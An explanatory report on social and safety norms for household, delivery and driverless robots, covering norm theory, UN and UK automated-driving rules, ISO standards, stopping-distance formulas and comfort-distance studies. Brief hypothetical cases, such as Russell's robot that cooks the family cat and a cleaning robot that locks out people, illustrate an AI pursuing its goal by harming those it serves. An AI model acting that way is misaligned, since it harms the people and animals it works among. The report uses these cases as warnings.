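# Social and safety norms for robots in homes and streets

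## What norms ask of a robot near people and animals

Robots now drive on public roads, carry parcels and meals along sidewalks, and work in homes and care facilities. The people around them expect them not only to finish their tasks but also to follow the rules of the place, many of which are unwritten. A safety norm is a rule or custom meant to prevent injury, whether or not it appears in a law or technical standard. A social norm is a shared expectation about how to behave in a situation, which people uphold through approval and blame rather than law.

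A household robot is carrying a cup of hot tea across a living room where a four-year-old is playing on the carpet and a dog is asleep beside the sofa. The adult who sent it probably said only "bring me my tea," but also takes it for granted that the robot will not scald the child or roll over the dog's tail. The robot should keep some clearance, or gap, between itself and whatever it passes. It should not come up suddenly behind the child, start a noisy motor next to the dog's ear, or park in the doorway. If the child shouts at it to hand over the cup, it should go on obeying the adult.

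### Where the expectations come from

These expectations have four sources, and the consequences of a breach depend on the source.

| Source | In the living room | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A company may not sell a robot that is dangerous in ordinary use | Regulators order recalls or fines; courts award damages |
| Technical standard | A moving arm may press against a person only up to a stated force | Test laboratories withhold certification; buyers and insurers turn the product down |
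| Safety custom | Hot drinks do not travel over a child's head | Someone steps in on the spot, and people blame whoever was careless |
| Social custom | Go around two people who are talking, not between them | Annoyed looks, complaints, and eventually a robot that stays in the closet |

Laws spell out much more than customs do. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014) notes that a legal norm specifies when it applies, whom it binds and the penalty for breaking it. A social norm is much vaguer, and usually nobody can say when it began. Technical standards are the most exact, because expert committees write them with measurable limits, but following one is often voluntary until a law, a contract or a customer requires it. An engineer can put a force limit straight into a test plan, but someone must first define a norm like "Don't crowd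 the child" in centimeters, which takes experiments on the distances people find comfortable.

Informal penalties such as gossip and cold shoulders also work oddly on a robot, because they depend on the offender minding them. The robot's owner or maker bears the penalty instead, by losing people's trust. In *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement*, Lawrence (2023) had people play a competitive scavenger hunt against Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm. For one group, the robot broke four norms: it took the participant's object instead of its own, damaged boxes marked fragile, made a disruptive noise in a shared laboratory, and used up part of the participant's turn. That group trusted the robot less, enjoyed the game less and felt more discomfort than the control group. Taking a rival's object is a fairly serious offense, so the experiment doesn't show how much trust a robot loses by doing something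 milder, such as passing a little too close.

### What a norm is

In *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri defines social norms by what people expect of one another. Enough people in a group must know of a rule and take it to apply to a certain kind of situation. They must also prefer to follow it if they expect enough others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and to think everyone ought to (a normative expectation). If either expectation fails, people may stop following the rule. Bicchieri distinguishes social norms from moral ones, which people treat as unconditional. For example, people can reasonably excuse skipping their dues by saying that nobody else pays, but they can't excuse cruelty by saying that others are cruel. This distinction is useful to robot builders because a robot may safely adapt to local habits about who goes first through a door, but it should not become rougher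 with the dog because the children are.

Bicchieri also distinguishes conventions from social norms. Self-interest keeps a convention going, because everybody gains from driving on the same side of the road and it hardly matters which side. Following a social norm, however, often means giving something up. For a robot, passing on the right in a corridor is close to a convention, a setting that someone can look up once. Waiting while a slow walker goes first delays the robot's task, so the robot has to put that norm ahead of finishing sooner on every trip.

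*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) gives a shorter definition with much the same parts. It defines a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, which enough members of a community both follow and demand of each other. Lining up to order coffee is a norm because people do it and insist that others do too. Taking milk in coffee is also common, but it counts as a preference because nobody insists that others do the same.

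On both accounts, a norm exists in people's beliefs. Bicchieri imagines that everyone on earth but one person has vanished. A broken chair would still be there, but the norms would be gone. A robot's sensors can detect the chair itself, but can only detect evidence of a norm in what people do and say.

### Why norms are hard for a machine

People learn norms flexibly, hold them in an organized structure, call up the ones that fit the context, and keep revising them. A robot would have to do all four in some form.

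A newcomer to a cafeteria glances around to see whether people clear their own trays. Malle and colleagues list four kinds of evidence for this sort of learning: explicit instruction, other people's behavior, the costs and benefits of that behavior, and approval or disapproval. All four give a machine trouble. Instructions are rare and leave out most of the context. Behavior shows what people do without showing why. On a hot beach many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only the line is a norm. To use costs and benefits, a robot would have to work out what people were after and what they gave up. Disapproval is the clearest signal, but somebody has to break the rule first, and nobody wants a robot to find out about hot tea and children that way. (The language models that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, placed in a simulated community with invented rules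 did learn mainly from their own violations.)

Norms differ in how widely people share them and in how strong they are. When Malle and colleagues asked people which norms applied in various everyday scenes, 94% named the most common norm and 21% named the eighth most common. The norms seemed to form networks, with the widely shared ones at the core. A norm's strength can range from "frowned upon" to "forbidden," and Malle and colleagues suggest recording it as a number, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 optional and 1 required.

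The robot needs those weights when norms conflict. Suppose the child rolls into the robot's path, the only clear path runs past the sleeping dog's nose, and stopping would block the doorway. Every option breaks some norm, and the robot needs a record that waking the dog is a smaller wrong than bringing hot tea within a child's reach. A system that has only learned to imitate people has no such record and cannot detect the conflict or explain its choice afterwards. Designers also can't copy the way people organize their norms, because psychologists know little about it.

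Norms also depend on context. Of the norms people listed for scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% were specific to that scene. Which norms apply depends on the room, the hour, the event, the people present and the robot's own role. For example, *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) notes that Google Assistant can report the weather but cannot yet recognize that it should keep quiet while its owner is asleep. In 2019, Malle and colleagues thought machines could not recognize a relation like "this person, in this role, does this in this room". Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, can now describe many such scenes, but they often fail to act on the norms that apply. In *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026), such models were given simulated everyday tasks and reached the goal in 67.4% of trials, but followed the relevant unstated norm in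 24.7%.

Finally, norms change. Attitudes to smoking changed quickly, and a household's norms can change even faster when a baby starts to crawl, the dog goes deaf, or a grandparent moves in and wants the doors shut. Malle and colleagues propose that designers supply a first estimate of how many people follow each norm, which the robot then corrects by watching and asking. But a robot that sees a teenager run down the hall with a bowl of soup cannot easily tell whether the rule about hot liquids is weakening or the teenager is just breaking it. Counting how many people follow the rule does not settle this, because people sometimes keep demanding that a norm be followed after many have stopped following it. Some people will also deliberately teach a robot the wrong thing.

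Malle and colleagues conclude that the safest approach is a hybrid in which designers build in the legal, moral and social norms for a particular role in a particular community, and the robot learns the rest on the job. This seems right for the robot with the tea, provided the built-in set covers every norm whose breach could hurt someone. The robot can learn other things later, such as where the family keeps its slippers.

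### Norms nobody states

Someone still has to think of a norm before it can be built into a robot. In *3 principles for creating safer AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2017) describes a domestic robot whose owner is late home from work. The children are hungry, the fridge is empty, and the robot sees the cat. It has not learned that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value, so it cooks the cat. Russell expects that one such incident would end the domestic robot industry.

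No parent tells a babysitter not to cook the cat. A robot would not learn this rule by watching the family either, because when people obey a prohibition there is usually nothing to see. Bicchieri points out that an observer cannot tell whether people avoid an act because a norm forbids it or for some other reason. A robot could spend ten years in a house and never see anyone cook the cat, or a turnip if the family dislikes turnips.

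Adding "but not the cat" to the instruction fixes only one case. In another, from University of Washington lecture slides, a robot told to keep a room as clean as possible might kill the dirty pet cat, or at least lock it out. Locking out the humans would keep the room even cleaner.

In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell proposes a machine whose only purpose is to realize human values. It starts out uncertain what those values are, which gives it a reason to check with people, and it learns about them from the choices people make. Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won't feed you the cat)* describes the robot Russell hopes for, which sees the empty fridge and the cat and calls the mother to ask.

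A robot planning dinner has time to phone someone and ask. A robot carrying a full cup as a child runs toward it has perhaps a second to act, so it needs to know the norm beforehand. Russell observes that much of what people write is about somebody doing something and other people getting upset about it. Written text therefore records disapproval that a robot would not see in a well-behaved household. Language models have been trained on a great deal of such text, so a robot that runs on one probably won't harm the cat. The results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that it may still break milder unstated norms.

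### The robots, and how they choose what to do

The mix of norms varies with the machine. Self-driving cars are heavy and fast, and many written traffic laws apply to them, as do customs about when to yield or wave someone on. Delivery robots are slow and light, but they share the sidewalk with dogs, strollers and wheelchairs. Household robots range from vacuum cleaners to machines with arms, and every home has its own customs. Care robots work with frail or ill people, and often a resident, a nurse and a relative may all give them orders.

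The simplest of these machines make almost no choices. A Roomba robot vacuum follows a procedure that its designers predict will usually work. The Future of Life Institute notes that if a kitten has left a mess on the carpet, the Roomba will smear it all over the living room.

More capable robots repeat a loop many times a second. Software uses data from cameras, laser scanners and other sensors to estimate where the robot is, what surrounds it and how each thing is moving. The planner, the part of the software that chooses the robot's path or next actions, combines that estimate with the goal. A controller turns the choice into motor commands, the robot moves a little, and the loop starts again with fresh data. Often one planner works out the sequence of actions (fetch the cup, cross the room, hand it over) while a faster one works out the path. Either planner can apply norms. In the system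 that Ribino and Lodato describe, the robot uses social norms to add desirable actions to its plan or delete undesirable ones as the situation changes. An onlooker cannot easily tell which part of the loop went wrong, because a robot that mistook the dog for a cushion and a robot with no rule about dogs will both run into the dog.

Path planners typically compare many candidate paths, and a designer can include a norm as either a constraint or a penalty. With a constraint, the planner rejects any path that brings a cup within, say, half a meter of a child, however short that path is. With a penalty, the planner keeps the path as a candidate but gives it a worse score. If passing close to a dog adds five penalty points and each extra second of travel adds one, the robot will take a detour of up to five seconds to keep away from the dog.

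The simulated community of Li and colleagues contains both. Walls block movement, which makes them constraints. A move that breaks a norm remains possible, but a public sanction follows, and the score for that step becomes

R = R_task − λω

where R_task is the reward for progress on the task, ω is 1 if the move draws a sanction and 0 if it does not, and λ is the size of the penalty. With a small λ, breaking the norm can pay. Economists also speak of norms as constraints, but in their picture, as Bicchieri notes, the expected punishment is what holds people back. In a planner's terms that is a cost.

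A large enough reward can outweigh any penalty, so a penalty alone is a poor way to keep hot tea away from a child. Constraints can't be outweighed, but too many of them may leave the planner with no path, so the robot stops. One algorithm that Malle and colleagues cite handles such conflicts by obeying as many norms as it can and keeping the total penalty for violations low. It penalizes longer violations and violations of stronger norms more heavily, but someone still has to decide how strong each norm is.

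## Finding the laws and technical standards that apply

Legislators, regulators and standards committees have already made that decision for some norms, so a designer starts by collecting their rules. Which rules apply depends on the robot's legal category, where it will operate and who will use it. A driverless taxi is a motor vehicle, and in many countries an authority has to approve it before it can carry anyone. A robot that brings tea is a machine or a household appliance, and its maker can often sell it after assessing it in-house. A delivery robot may fit neither category and be subject mostly to city and state sidewalk laws.

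It helps to note beside each rule whether it is in force yet, who must follow it, and whether it contains a number a test engineer could check. Many of the most important rules for robots near people contain no such number.

### The UN rules for automated driving

On June 24, 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. These systems do all the steering, braking, accelerating and signaling. Both sets have the same technical requirements, but they belong to different treaties, so they become law in different ways.

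UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty whose members recognize one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the text on July 30, 2026, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and two classes of light vehicle.

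The other text, the Global Technical Regulation, falls under a 1998 treaty. Eleven countries and the European Union voted for the regulation and three countries abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Each country then decides through its own lawmaking process whether to adopt all or part of it. The United States voted in favor, but the law firm Sidley says in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the country "almost certainly will not" write the text into its own regulations.

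The requirements for the driving itself are short and general. In the draft that Sidley quotes, "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision." The system must also detect and respond to whatever is relevant to its driving and, if it can't avoid a collision, try to make it less severe.

Officials and industry experts have been working out how to interpret such clauses. Another clause forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic, but any car that joins a highway makes other drivers adjust their speed. A British proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would clarify that this is normal interaction and does not break the rule. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes a proposal from the engineering body SAE on the collision clause. The manufacturer would have to analyze the root cause of any collision during real-world testing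 and, if the driving system played a part, show how it had dealt with the cause before approval, so a single test collision would not end an application.

The experts also disagreed about who counts as an "other road user." In May 2026 the organization Sentient Futures proposed including animals. The draft already listed animal behaviors in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether including animals would mean a car had to respond to insects. The group postponed the question until after the June vote.

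### How a manufacturer shows that it complies

The driving clauses are so general that most of the work is showing that a vehicle meets them. The main document is the safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. One claim might be that the car can stop for a person who steps out between parked vans. The argument would be that the sensors detect the person early enough, the software predicts that the person will keep walking, and the brakes stop the car in time. The evidence might include simulated crossings, track tests with a dummy and records from real streets.

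The manufacturer must also describe the operational design domain, the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to work. If the domain includes night driving but all the dummy tests took place at noon, an assessor has good reason to ask for more tests. Sidley notes that authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or additional tests, and that they judge whether a simulator is credible enough to count as evidence.

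The safety management system applies to the company as well as the car. It is the set of procedures the manufacturer uses to find and control hazards, from early development until long after the sale. Internal and external auditors check it periodically. For example, a company would need a procedure for deciding who may approve a software update that lets its cars pass closer to cyclists.

In-service monitoring and reporting begins after the launch. The manufacturer tracks how its vehicles perform, investigates safety-relevant events, reports them to the authorities and revises its list of hazards. Each vehicle carries a data recorder to support this.

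GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that Japan's representative told the World Forum the drafts rely more on these three duties than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This lets the rules cover hazards that have no standard test, but it works less well for milder social norms. A car that regularly passes a little too close to people without touching anyone may never produce an event that its maker has to report. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, and officials are already planning amendments.

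A company also needs the national rules. The European Union already had approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, which include a safety management system. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards that do not explicitly address fully driverless systems. As *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) explains, state governments therefore do most of the regulating of driverless operations. A company needs a separate list of rules for each state where it drives. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, is updating its voluntary guidance.

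### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is more explicit than the UN rules about what the law expects of vehicles around other people. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if its maker designed or adapted it to travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally." When judging safety, the transport secretary must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The Act sets two aims for that statement: authorized vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads should be safer with them than without them.

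The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a draft published for consultation that June, explains that a careful and competent driver is better than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. Britain's law reform commissions had considered two other standards: a driver who never causes an at-fault accident, and anything safer overall than the average driver. When an earlier government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some critics called it unambitious for a machine that never gets tired, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet it. The government kept it as a minimum, arguing that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard and that a stricter one would go beyond the UN rules and delay deployment.

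The draft has ten principles. Self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users;
2. stay under control;
3. anticipate hazards;
4. adapt to the road and weather;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for all;
7. interact safely with other road users;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. stay within their design limits;
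10. suit the territory where they drive.

Principles 5, 6 and 7 say the most about other road users, and each leaves a good deal for the designer to work out.

| Principle | Wording in the draft | What a designer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | "behaving in a way other road users understand" | How early to brake so that someone waiting to cross can tell the car will stop |
| 6 | "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users" | Which groups to count separately, and how much extra risk is disproportionate |
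| 7 | "being considerate around pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people" | How much more room and time to give a child than an adult |

Principle 6 would stop a manufacturer from offsetting extra injuries to cyclists with fewer injuries to passengers. Principle 7 comes closest to a social norm, since a driver can be inconsiderate without endangering anyone. For example, most people would call it rude for a car to creep forward while an old man is still crossing, even if it never comes close enough to hit him.

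The consultation closed on September 9, 2026. ITS UK, an industry association, supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asked for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. The UK government plans to lay the final statement before Parliament in 2027 and expects to have the whole regulatory framework in place late that year, according to its *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). For designers, the ten principles are a good guide to the coming law, though their wording will probably change.

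Some cities add their own layer of approval. A driverless taxi service in London needs a government permit, which requires the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. In October 2026 the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported evidence of hesitant vehicles and unexpected maneuvers. The Assembly was also unconvinced that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's complex roads. The national consultation cites such results, including the self-driving company Waymo's figure of 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers. But under Principle 10, comparisons with human drivers should come from comparable places and circumstances, so Waymo's American record would be weak evidence for a London service.

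### Why the designer chooses the numbers

"As safe as a careful driver" describes a result, but neither the UN clauses nor the British principles give the speed and distance an engineer needs to decide how a car should pass a child standing at the curb. A proposed passage for the UN guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves this to manufacturers. They should explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do, and they may combine several approaches, none of which is considered better in advance.

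One approach compares the system with a reference driver, but designers can choose different speeds from the same data. Suppose a company records 1,000 alert drivers passing children at the curb on 30 mph streets and finds that half slow to 20 mph or less and nine in ten slow to 25 mph or less. A designer who uses the median driver as the reference will choose 20 mph, while one who considers nine in ten alert drivers careful enough will choose 25 mph.

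The alternative is to describe good behavior and have someone judge the car against it, as a driving examiner does. Britain's driving-test and vehicle-certification agencies have adapted the examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training program for examiners. Participants in six public workshops commissioned by the British government also tended to describe careful driving as behavior rather than as statistics. An examiner can fail a car for passing a child too fast without naming a speed, but the car's software still has to produce a speed, whether an engineer set it or the system learned it from examples.

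Traffic codes include some numerical guidance. The Highway Code advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 meters when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph, and at least 2 meters when passing someone walking in the road. Under Principle 1, the British government would consider that advice when authorizing a vehicle. A designer should therefore search the code before running an experiment.

Regulators could instead set a numerical target for crashes, as some people asked the British government to do. The government declined, mainly because early fleets will be too small to show whether they have met the target. For example, if careful drivers have one serious crash per 10 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. Crash figures also arrive too late to help an official who has to decide before the launch.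 Even a good crash target would not determine the passing speed, because a fleet can meet the target in many ways, some of them unpleasant for pedestrians.

Measurements taken before anyone gets hurt are more useful for design. European Commission research, which GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026) lists among recent submissions, tested such measures on driving recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. These results suggest which quantities to limit but not what the limits should be, and a measure that works for cars following one another may work badly for a child at the curb.

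This freedom is useful because a fixed clearance that is sensible on a wide road could make a car stop dead in a narrow one, and a rule written around today's sensors could soon be out of date. But two approved cars may behave differently around the same child, and people on the street can't know what either manufacturer decided. For this reason, ITS UK seems right to request objective metrics. If the government doesn't publish any, a manufacturer can at least record each number and the reason for it in its safety case, so that an assessor can challenge a specific figure.

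### Robots in homes and public buildings

Indoor robots come under product-safety law and technical standards. The central international standard is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots*, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2014. It covers mobile servant robots, such as one that carries tea; physical assistant robots, which help a person move; and person carriers. It excludes robots that travel faster than 20 km/h, toys, flying robots, industrial robots, military robots and medical devices. Because medical devices are excluded, two care robots with the same wheels and arms may need to meet different standards if one maker sells its robot as a medical device.

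The standard requires the maker to identify hazards and reduce each risk to an acceptable level. It provides for inherently safe design, protective measures and information for the user. For an arm that could hit someone, the maker might fit a weaker motor, add a sensor that stops the arm on contact, and warn the owner in the manual. The standard mainly covers harm to people, but also includes harm to domestic animals where appropriate.

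ISO 13482 allows for physical contact between robots and people. But according to its summary, no complete and internationally recognized data existed when it was published on how hard an impact must be to cause pain or injury. Manufacturers therefore have to find or choose that threshold themselves.

In June 2026, the standard's second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft in the approval phase, and the 2014 edition was still current. The new edition extends the standard from personal care robots to service robots in general, including those in professional and commercial use. It also gives more detail on functional safety, which is whether a protective function such as an emergency stop still works when a part fails. A maker with a robot in development should therefore read both editions and check which is in force before booking a certification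 test.

In the European Union, standards like these have legal effect through the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which replaces an older directive on January 20, 2027. The regulation sets essential safety requirements in general terms. If the European Commission has listed a standard under the regulation, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the requirements the standard covers. A maker can take another route, but then it has to prove compliance without that presumption.

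The regulation requires makers to consider both the risk of contact and the psychological stress that sharing a space with a machine can cause. Where relevant, a machine with some autonomy should respond to people appropriately and communicate what it is about to do in a way its operators can understand. An outside body must assess certain safety functions that rely on machine learning. The regulation excludes many electrical household appliances, which other EU laws cover, so the maker of a home robot has to determine early which law applies.

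The usual response to danger is to cut the robot's power. This stops a wheeled robot, but a two-legged robot may fall on whoever is next to it, a problem that older standards did not have to address. ISO has started work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that must actively keep their balance. It is for industrial robots, though, so makers of humanoids for the home will also need other guidance on, for example, how the robot should behave around a toddler in a kitchen.

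### The gap in public places

Pericle Salvini and co-authors argue in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* that the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 wrongly treats public spaces, such as railway stations and shopping malls, as if they had the same hazards as private ones, such as homes and offices. They say the standard also lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders. They emphasize crowds, social norms (including the distances people expect others to keep), and misbehavior as features of public spaces.

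A robot that is safe at home can fail in a station. In a dense crowd, a robot that stops whenever someone comes near may get stuck, or people may trip over it. If it cuts through a line of people, someone may step back in surprise into a stroller. Teenagers may block it, climb on it or kick it. The manual doesn't help either, because the people at risk have never seen it.

Makers following the standard are already supposed to consider conditions they can reasonably foresee, and a conscientious maker would include a crowd in a station. But without a specific requirement, each maker and test laboratory has to decide how dense a crowd to test in and how much kicking a robot must withstand. A careless maker can leave these tests out and still cite its certificate.

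The second edition will cover more of the robots that Salvini and co-authors worry about, because commercial service robots often work among strangers. But ISO's summary of the new edition mentions only physical contact and functional safety, not crowds, social norms or misbehavior. The ISO 4448 series seems more directly relevant because it covers mobile robots in public areas such as sidewalks. Its first part, from 2024, is a technical report, a type of ISO document that gives information but sets no requirements, so a laboratory cannot certify a robot against it. A maker who wants to know how close a robot may pass to a stranger in a station will have to look at experiments with people.

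## Setting distance and speed around people

How close a robot may come to a stranger depends on whether it can stop in time and whether the stranger minds. Engineers can calculate the stopping distance from speeds, delays and brakes, but researchers have to find a comfortable distance by driving robots past people and asking how they felt.

The distance at which people feel comfortable can differ greatly from the distance that keeps them safe from injury. A light robot that slowly follows close behind someone may be unpleasant even if it can't hurt anyone, while someone absorbed in a phone may feel fine beside a machine that couldn't stop in time to avoid hitting them. However, the review *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation* treats discomfort as a loss of perceived safety and warns that it can lead to physical danger. For example, a pedestrian startled by a robot may step backwards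 off the curb.

### The distance needed to stop

The protective separation distance is the smallest gap at which a robot can still stop before a moving person reaches it. The formula for it comes from factories. ISO published it in a 2016 technical specification, then made it a binding annex of ISO 10218-2, the 2025 standard for industrial robot applications (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, 2026). The standard applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and where everyone allowed in is a working adult (ISO, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, 2025). It doesn't bind makers of household robots, but they can use the same method.

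The formula adds up:

1. how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes;
2. how far the robot travels before its brakes act;
3. how far the robot travels while braking;
4. a margin for sensor error and for a hand or foot that the sensor detects late.

For constant speeds and steady braking, *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives a version that amounts to

S = v_p(T + v_r/a) + v_rT + v_r²/2a + M

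where v_p is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, T the reaction time, a the rate of braking and M the margin. A related standard for machine guards sets the walking speed at 1.6 m/s, as *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes. Suppose the robot reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s², and the margin is 0.2 m.

| Robot's speed | Person's travel | Robot's travel before braking | Braking distance | Margin | Separation needed |
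|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 2.08 m | 0.30 m | 0.50 m | 0.20 m | 3.08 m |
| 0.6 m/s | 1.44 m | 0.18 m | 0.18 m | 0.20 m | 2.00 m |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.96 m | 0.09 m | 0.05 m | 0.20 m | 1.30 m |

Slowing from 1.0 to 0.3 m/s lets the robot come about 1.8 m closer to a person, mostly because a slower robot stops sooner and the person walks less far toward it in that time. A designer can also use the formula to find the maximum speed for a given distance. If a sofa hides everything more than 2 m away, this robot should go no faster than 0.6 m/s.

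The reaction time covers every step from the sensor to the brakes, including any AI model that interprets the scene. At 1.0 m/s, each extra tenth of a second adds 0.26 m. A robot that waited a second for a vision-language model to recognize a child would need another 2.6 m, so a faster and simpler system should control the brakes. Braking harder, at 2 m/s², reduces the 3.08 m in the table to 2.03 m but also tilts the surface of the tea by more than 11 degrees.

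The calculation is less certain for legged robots because a humanoid's stopping time depends on how it balances and where it is in its stride. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* therefore uses the longest measured stopping time and doesn't present the result as a certified distance.

The assumed walking speed can also be too low outside a factory. If a child runs at 3 m/s, a robot traveling at 1.0 m/s needs a separation of 4.9 m, which is longer than many living rooms.

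### Working closer than the formula allows

Even when moving very slowly, the robot in the example needs to stay 0.68 m from a person, which covers the 0.48 m the person travels during the reaction time plus the margin. If it followed the formula strictly, it could never get close enough to someone in a chair to hand them a cup.

Factory robots usually slow down gradually. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes work cells in which a laser scanner monitors the floor around a robot arm. The arm stops when a worker enters an inner zone and moves at full speed when the outer zone is clear. In between, its speed increases linearly with the worker's distance. The tea robot could do the same. If its speed rose linearly from zero at 0.68 m to 1.0 m/s at 3.08 m, it would satisfy the formula at every distance in that range.

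This much caution can make a robot very slow. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) simulated an arm that repeated a pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds near a person whose movements they had recorded. A standard speed filter, which assumed that the person was always walking toward the arm at 1.6 m/s, held the arm to about 15% of its planned pace, and it finished 41 rounds. Another method used the person's measured speed and acceleration to predict the smallest gap that would occur while the arm was stopping. An arm that used this prediction and could leave its path finished 994 rounds, but it strayed far from the path, which in a real factory could mean hitting equipment or confusing a worker. Letting the arm slow down as well, and limiting how far it could swerve, cut the average path error by 63%.

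A mobile robot could benefit in the same way, since it hardly needs to stay 3 m behind someone who is walking away. But it would then depend on its person tracker, which can't predict anything about a child it has lost behind an armchair.

When a robot has to work within arm's reach of people, designers limit the force of a collision instead. In a simple model from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, the peak force is

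F = v√(kμ)

where v is the speed at which the robot and the body part meet, k is the stiffness of the contact and μ combines their effective masses. Halving the speed halves the force. To get the same result from padding alone, the designer would have to cut the stiffness to a quarter.

ISO 10218-2 lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body, but the standard covers working adults, so a maker shouldn't assume that those limits protect a toddler or a frail 90-year-old. Force limits also don't prevent scalds. A robot carrying hot tea should stay far enough from people that it can stop before reaching them, then halt and let an adult come and take the cup.

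### The distance people find comfortable

Proxemics is the study of the distances people keep from one another and find comfortable. The anthropologist Edward Hall, who named the field, divided the space around a person into four zones. The intimate zone extends to 0.45 m, the personal zone to 1.2 m, and the social zone to 3.6 m. Everything farther away is the public zone. Hall stressed that the distances depend on situation and culture.

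Robot designers often borrow the boundaries at 0.45 and 1.2 m. But people walking past each other typically keep only about 0.75 m apart at the closest point, according to *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* (Wojcikiewicz, Billard and Paez-Granados, 2026). A robot that stayed out of everyone's personal zone, at least 1.2 m away, would keep farther from people than they keep from each other, and it would hardly move on a busy sidewalk.

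Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, tested how close a robot can comfortably pass people. At Eindhoven University of Technology, 32 people each walked down a mock corridor 36 times while Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels, came toward them at 0.35 m/s and passed at distances from 50 to 130 cm. After each pass, they rated their comfort on a seven-point scale. The average rating rose from 4.12 at 50 cm to 6.65 at 110 cm. From 90 cm on, another 10 cm made no significant difference.

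The ratings fit a curve that rises steeply and then levels off:

comfort = 1 + a₀(1 − e^(−d²/2σ²))

Here d is the passing distance, a₀ sets how high the curve rises, and σ sets how far out it keeps rising. For Pepper, a₀ was 5.71 and σ was about 39 cm, taking the midpoint of the fits for trials in which the robot came closer each time and trials in which it moved away. Increasing the distance from 50 to 80 cm adds about 1.8 points of comfort, while a further increase to 110 cm adds only about 0.6.

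Comfort changes gradually with distance, so someone has to decide how much comfort is enough. Neggers and colleagues used a score of 6 out of 7 as an example, though they called the choice arbitrary, and got a distance of 80 cm. They measured from the center of the robot to the center of the person, which left only about 36 cm of open space between the two. A designer who confuses these measures will be off by about 44 cm.

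The scores are slightly unreliable. Participants gave an average of 5.64 when the robot came closer with each pass and 6.19 when it moved farther away, probably because they were comparing each pass with the one before. Unlike commuters, they had also signed up to meet a robot.

Wojcikiewicz and colleagues studied recordings of robots among ordinary pedestrians in Switzerland, the United States and South Korea. Where robots mostly drove at about 1.5 m/s, people left them up to 0.23 m more space than they left one another when there was room, and 0.05 m more in denser crowds. The difference was small and inconsistent around a robot that mostly stood still. The robots also differed in shape, and one carried a rider, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed. The recordings also show only the space people managed to keep, which in a crowd may be less than they wanted.

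### What changes the comfortable distance

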